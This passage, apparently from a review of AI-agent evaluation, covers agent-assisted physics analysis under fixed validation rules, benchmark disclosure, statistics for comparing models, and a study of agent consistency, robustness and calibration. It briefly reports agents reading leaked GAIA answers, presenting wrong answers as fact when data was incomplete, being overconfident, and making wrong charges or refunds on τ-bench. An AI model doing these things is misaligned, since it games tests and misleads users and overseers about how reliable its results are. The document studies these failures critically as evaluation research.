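Agents may still be able to explore freely if the rules for accepting a result are strict enough. Gao, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (November 2026), a case study on simulated data for CEPC, a proposed electron-positron collider in China. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to repeat a published study of quantum correlations in Higgs boson decays, then to investigate an effect that study had not explained.

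The agent could inspect files, write code, propose explanations and run tests on separate copies of the analysis, but it could not change the main analysis without a physicist's approval. Before evaluating the full simulation, the group fixed the definitions, event selection, random seeds and statistical method. Only fixed scripts, run on files with recorded checksums, could produce the numbers in the paper. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents and used to detect changes to the file.

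An early finding shows why the separation is useful. The analysis keeps only isolated muons, which have little other activity around them. In a first sample of 1,000 simulated events, this requirement seemed to shift the measured quantity by 0.661, a very large effect. With the final definitions, the shift in the same sample was 0.235, with a standard error of 0.273. In the full sample of 200,000 events, it was 0.043, with a standard error of 0.019. An agent free to report its first result would have published an effect about 15 times larger than the full-sample value.

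The agent also looked for a physical cause. It first considered whether muons near reconstructed jets failed the isolation requirement more often, but a check showed that the list of jets could include the muon itself, so it used the distance to the quarks in the simulation instead. Of the muons closest to a quark, 8.6 percent passed the requirement, compared with 97 to 98 percent of those far away. This kind of investigation would be hard to plan as a fixed sequence of tools, because each test depended on the result of the one before.

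The agent reproduced the four published values to within about 2 percent. However, the four values come from overlapping samples, and the agent could have looked up the published numbers, although it was told not to use them. The full simulation also included the events from the development stage. Most importantly, this was one closely supervised project, so it provides no success rate. Gao and colleagues also didn't record how much time the physicists spent on it, so it is unclear whether the approach saves work.

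Fixed scripts can still contain mistakes, so they work best alongside validated tools. An agent can write its own code to explore, then use validated tools to produce the final numbers wherever they exist.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers can compare two agents' success rates only if they know what differed between the agents. The HEPTABench framework separates the task, starting material, model, scaffold, domain tools and provider, and Menzo and colleagues record all of them for each run. The table lists the main details a report should include.

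| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and provider | Providers can use different system instructions or settings for the same model |
| Scaffold version and its rules for memory, retries and stopping | HEPTAPOD's scaffold allowed two corrections of malformed calls, which kept some runs going |
| All prompts and starting files | In trial runs for HEPTABench, GPT models in Codex ignored the domain tools until the prompt told them to prefer these |
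| Available and disabled tools, with versions | The Claude agents in the long-lived-particle task had no web search, so they could not use it to look up an answer |
| Versions of external programs and the environment | In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a mismatch between the agent's software and the grader's cost 13 runs |
| Time and cost limits, and all human interventions | A physicist's correction can turn a failure into a success |
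| The output, log and score of every run, with the grading code | Others can apply a different success criterion without running the model again |

Even a careful comparison can change more than one thing. In the Haiku experiment, the variant with domain tools also had instructions to use them and a slightly newer version of Claude Code, as Menzo and colleagues disclose. The improvement from 6 to 63 successes is therefore the combined effect of all three changes. Results also depend on how well researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one.

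Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Researchers can use one scaffold for every model, which gives a ranking for that scaffold, or test every model with every scaffold, which also shows whether the ranking changes between scaffolds. With four models, three scaffolds and ten tasks, running every combination ten times takes 1,200 runs, or about $13,000 at the $10.71 that a GPT-5.5 run cost on Collider-Bench. Using a single scaffold would cut that to 400 runs.

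## How models differ in reliability and robustness

Suppose two models attempt the same task ten times each with the same scaffold, and the first succeeds eight times and the second five. This is almost no evidence that the first model is better. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.35, so two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if the second model had succeeded at most twice.

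### Comparing two models fairly

The number of runs per model that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates *p₁* and *p₂* is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

By this calculation, distinguishing a rate of 80 percent from one of 50 percent takes 36 runs per model, or about 45 with Fisher's test, which is stricter. Distinguishing 80 percent from 70 percent takes 290 runs per model.

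The more models an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance. If 20 models all had a true success rate of 50 percent, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one succeeded in eight or more of ten runs. The winner of a large comparison therefore tends to do worse when retested. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using the first set of runs to pick the leading models and then comparing those models on new runs.

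With several tasks, both models should attempt the same ones, because the evaluator can then subtract their success rates task by task. The standard error of the average difference over *T* tasks is

SE = s_d / √T,

where *s_d* is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose each model's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.35. If each model had its own set of 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 11 percentage points. If both attempt the same 20 tasks and tend to find the same ones hard, with a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 5 points. Even so, a close ranking can mean little. On Collider-Bench, GPT-5.5 had the best mean distance on six tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on four, and ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly 75 percent of the time.

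Models should also be compared on the same scaffold, though a shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists two results for that model on CORE-Bench Hard, 42.2 percent (19 of 45 tasks) with one scaffold and 33.3 percent (15 of 45) with another, a gap that could be due to chance. But Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the same model did so much better with Claude Code that the group declared the benchmark solved, although part of the gain came from correcting some grading errors by hand. A ranking based on either of the first two scaffolds would have badly underrated the model.

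### Twenty models on the Higgs pipeline

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues compared 20 models from 2025 and earlier on the five steps of their Higgs pipeline. The models included GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models as well as open ones such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b. Each model except Gemini 2.5 Pro ran each step about ten times. The GPT-5 and Gemini families had the highest success rates on most steps. Smaller and open models generally did worse, though gpt-oss-120b succeeded in some runs.

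The group treats these rates as qualitative, which is sensible with ten runs per step. The finding that two model families lead is better evidence than any single rate, because it covers several models and steps. A newer model from a good family can still do worse than expected, as DeepSeek-v4-flash did in the DrSai tests.

The earlier test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 219 runs per stage, had a higher retry limit, different prompts and fewer stages than the test of the other models. Gemini's rates, such as 58 percent for data preparation, therefore can't be compared directly with theirs.

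The models also failed in different ways. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families made fewer errors of logic and syntax, while smaller and open models more often misread the prompt or mishandled the data. These patterns are also tentative, because a model that fails in 5 of its 50 runs provides only five errors to classify, and gpt-oss-120b assigned the labels, with no published check of its accuracy.

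Nine of the 20 models succeeded at least once at every step, and the researchers compared costs and effort only for these nine. That filter is easy to pass. A model with a success rate of *p* at each step passes it with probability

[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]⁵,

if it has ten independent runs at each of the five steps. With a success rate of only 20 percent, the probability is 57 percent.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of passing the filter | Chance that one run completes all five steps |
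|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 57% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 3% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 59% |

The filter therefore can't distinguish a model that would complete the pipeline more than half the time from one that would complete it once in 3,000 attempts. Failing the filter is more informative, because it means a model had no successes in about ten runs of some step, and the Wilson interval for 0 out of 10 goes up only to 28 percent. Each of the 11 excluded models probably had at least one step it could rarely do, even if it was good at the others.

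Preprocessing was the most expensive step for nearly all nine models. Separating signal from background was cheap because the script mostly calls a function that the researchers supply. Several models needed more calls to set the category boundaries, and the number of calls varied more. gpt-oss-120b seemed to cost almost nothing because it ran on the laboratory's own computing service.

A low cost per attempt can be misleading if many attempts fail. If a user can recognize a failure and start again, the average cost of one success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A step that costs $0.10 and succeeds 20 percent of the time costs $0.50 per success, while one that costs $0.30 and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $0.33. These figures exclude the cost of finding the failures, which may be higher than either.

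### Fifteen models on two general benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the broadest comparison of models that measures both consistency and robustness with many repeats. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Their tasks were general, and no study has tested as many models this way on a scientific pipeline.

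The two benchmarks were a set of 165 GAIA questions and the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong reference answers, so the main results use the other 26. The errors had lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was 52.8 percent on the original set and 71.8 percent on the corrected one.

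Each benchmark had one scaffold for all models, and the protocol called for five runs per task. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency covers the outcome, the path and the resources the agent uses.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps under changed conditions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. They used GPT-4o to search the run records for broken rules. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

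Resource use varied a lot between runs on GAIA. The consistency score is e^(−v), where *v* is the ratio of standard deviation to mean, averaged across types of resource such as time and cost. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which means its resource use typically varied by about 49 percent of the mean. It scored 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to about 17 percent.

The study's main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of model releases. Its online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows that average accuracy ranged from 17 to 80 percent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

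Comparing the two ranges slightly understates the newer models' improvement, because the scales differ. An agent with near-zero accuracy can still have a high consistency score, and a robustness score that starts at 0.92 has little room to rise. A small rise in the reliability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a small improvement for the user.

The dashboard also describes repairs to the test. In some cases the agent had access to a folder of correct GAIA answers or found a copy of them on the web. Other faults worked against the agent, such as a missing program that made every spreadsheet task fail. A comparison between old and new models is fair only if both ran with the same repairs.

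None of the 15 models is still the newest from its developer. The dashboard has no results for Claude Opus 4.8, which several of the physics studies used, or for GPT-6.2 Astra. Princeton University has also paused adding new models to its main leaderboard. The study's conclusions therefore apply to models up to mid-2026, and the trend may have changed since.

### Faults, new formats and reworded requests

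Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio,

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1).

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent, its robustness is 0.75. They made three kinds of change:

- Faults: tools sometimes timed out, returned an error or sent back damaged data.
- Environment: dates, field names and the layout of the tools' output changed, but the content did not.
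- Prompts: GPT-4o rewrote each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google gives these results for four named models.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Faults | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
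| GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Rewording lowered accuracy more than faults did in seven of the eight rows, the exception being Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA shows a similar pattern. Across its 15 agents, robustness averaged 0.97 for faults, 0.98 for the environment and 0.82 for prompts, and rewording lowered accuracy more than faults did for 13 of them. Prompt robustness on GAIA also rose from the older to the newer Gemini models, so sensitivity to wording isn't fixed.

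The smaller Flash models were about as consistent as the Pro models, or more so. This supports the group's finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones. The Gemini 2.5 pair on GAIA is the clearest comparison. The two models had the same consistency and similar accuracies, so the smaller model's failures can't explain much of its consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope with broken tools but not with a casually worded request. Part of the explanation may be that the two tests were not equally severe. Every run in the prompt test had a reworded request, but few tool calls in the fault test actually failed. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects faults interrupts 20 percent of calls, then makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The agent therefore gets an error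 in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2 percent, of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no error at all in about 65 percent of its runs.

The mix of faults was also mild. Nine out of ten were visible failures such as timeouts, and only one in ten returned incomplete, malformed or empty data. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, incomplete data most often led agents to present wrong answers as fact. A fault score of 1.00 is therefore little evidence that an agent would notice a collision file missing half its events.

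The rewording may also sometimes change the meaning. The protocol removes very short rewrites but doesn't check that the others ask for the same thing as the original. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewrite names both France and Paris, which makes the question easier, and asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. Other rewrites may have become harder. On GAIA, where an answer has to match the reference, losing a detail about the format could cause a failure.

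Prompt robustness, the ratio of accuracy on reworded prompts to accuracy on the original prompts, can mislead when agents differ in accuracy. The least accurate agent on GAIA scored 12.9 percent and had a prompt robustness of 0.66, so rewording lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The agent with the highest overall score had an accuracy of 68.5 percent and a prompt robustness of 0.77, so it lost about 16 points. Its users would see about four times as many additional failures, even though its ratio is higher. Reporting both accuracies avoids this ambiguity.

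Because the ratio is capped at 1, random variation also lowers its average. For example, if a change has no real effect and the uncapped ratio is 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the average score is 0.975.

Small samples are a bigger problem on τ-bench. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a prompt robustness of 0.872, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 1.000. The published percentages fit 78 runs per condition, so GPT-5.2's score would mean 41 successes after rewording instead of 47. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. Changing formats lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy more than rewording did, giving an environment robustness of 0.919.

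A scientific pipeline needs its own robustness test. Prompt wording may matter less there, since results in HEP-Ex-Bench varied more between sessions than between kinds of prompt. An evaluator could rename a column, shorten an input file or add an outdated copy of the data, and run the agent with and without the change. If the normal success rate is 80 percent, detecting a drop to 70 percent takes about 290 runs per condition, so a small test can reveal only severe weaknesses.

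### Whether an agent can predict its failures

An unreliable agent is easier to use if its failures come with a warning. Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They compared the ratings with the results in three ways.

Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate on average. The group sorts the answers into bins by confidence and subtracts the average gap from 1:

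1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where bin *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* answers, with an average confidence of *c̄_b* and a success rate of *ȳ_b*. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so ratings given at random would score 0.5. The Brier score combines both. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

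Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 percent of their runs. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the failures. The second gives its right answers 95 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent. Its calibration score is only 0.875, yet a user could find every failure by checking the answers with low ratings. The second agent has the better Brier score, 0.97 compared with 0.79, on a scale where higher is better.

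Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and Claude models were the best calibrated. But on τ-bench, all the agents remained overconfident. On GAIA, only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination improved less than calibration. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model is right far more often, and its confidence ratings are closer to its average accuracy, but they barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's models did better on τ-bench, where discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. For most agents on that benchmark, though, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection would have.

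Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings, a simple method, because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. In a data analysis, a direct check, such as a test for zero weights, is likely to be more useful than a self-rating.

### Whether reliability is separate from capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is independent of capability and needs its own tests. In their view, developers can't rely on raising accuracy alone, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current models are still far from that on realistic tasks.

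How close to the limit an agent has to be is a question of arithmetic. Outcome consistency averages (2*pₜ* − 1)² over tasks. The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with an overall accuracy of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least

(2a − 1)².

An agent reaches this minimum if it has the same success rate on every task, and reaches the maximum of 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. By the same reasoning, pass^5 lies between *a*⁵ and *a*.

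| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% | 99% |

The objection is right about outcomes when accuracy is 99 percent, because very little room for inconsistency remains. But an agent with 80 percent accuracy might succeed in all five runs on anywhere from a third to four-fifths of tasks, and only repeated runs can show the actual share.

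On the 165 GAIA tasks, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.8 versus 52.5 percent) but had lower outcome consistency (0.60 versus 0.73). With this many tasks, the difference in consistency is probably not due to chance. This is good evidence that a more accurate model can be less consistent.

Low accuracy raises the minimum possible outcome consistency, just as high accuracy does. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9 percent accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79.2 percent, both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. The minimums at their accuracies are 0.55 and 0.34, respectively, so accuracy alone explains less of Gemini's score. Dividing each agent's distance above its minimum by the largest possible distance gives 0.64 for the less accurate agent and 0.76 for Gemini. This ratio is again the intraclass correlation, so Gemini's outcomes depend more on the task and less on chance.

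A model's consistency score can also stay the same when the model improves greatly. The dashboard's τ-bench figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five in the protocol. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree and 1/9 if they don't, so one can work out how many tasks of each kind there were.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 47 of 78 (60.3%) | 62 of 78 (79.5%) |
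| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks failed in all three runs | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The two models' outcome consistency scores differ by a single task. But the number of tasks solved in every run was about six higher for GPT-5.5, mostly because it solved tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this improvement, because a task scores 1 whether a model always solves it or always fails it. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from at most 50 percent to at least 69 percent. Twenty-six tasks are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but by this measure GPT-5.5 was more reliable for a user who needs a correct result from every run.

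The overall reliability score also depends on accuracy. If an agent is always completely confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy, because every success contributes 1 and every failure 0. An agent that solves more tasks but remains just as overconfident therefore gets a better predictability score. In the dashboard's averages, predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores.

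Rabanser and colleagues have a stronger case for the other parts of reliability, which even perfect accuracy barely constrains. An agent that solves every task may still take a different path each time, or use ten times as many tokens in one run as in the next. It is well calibrated only if it is also confident in its answers. An agent that succeeds every time with the original prompt and files might fail every time after someone renames a column.
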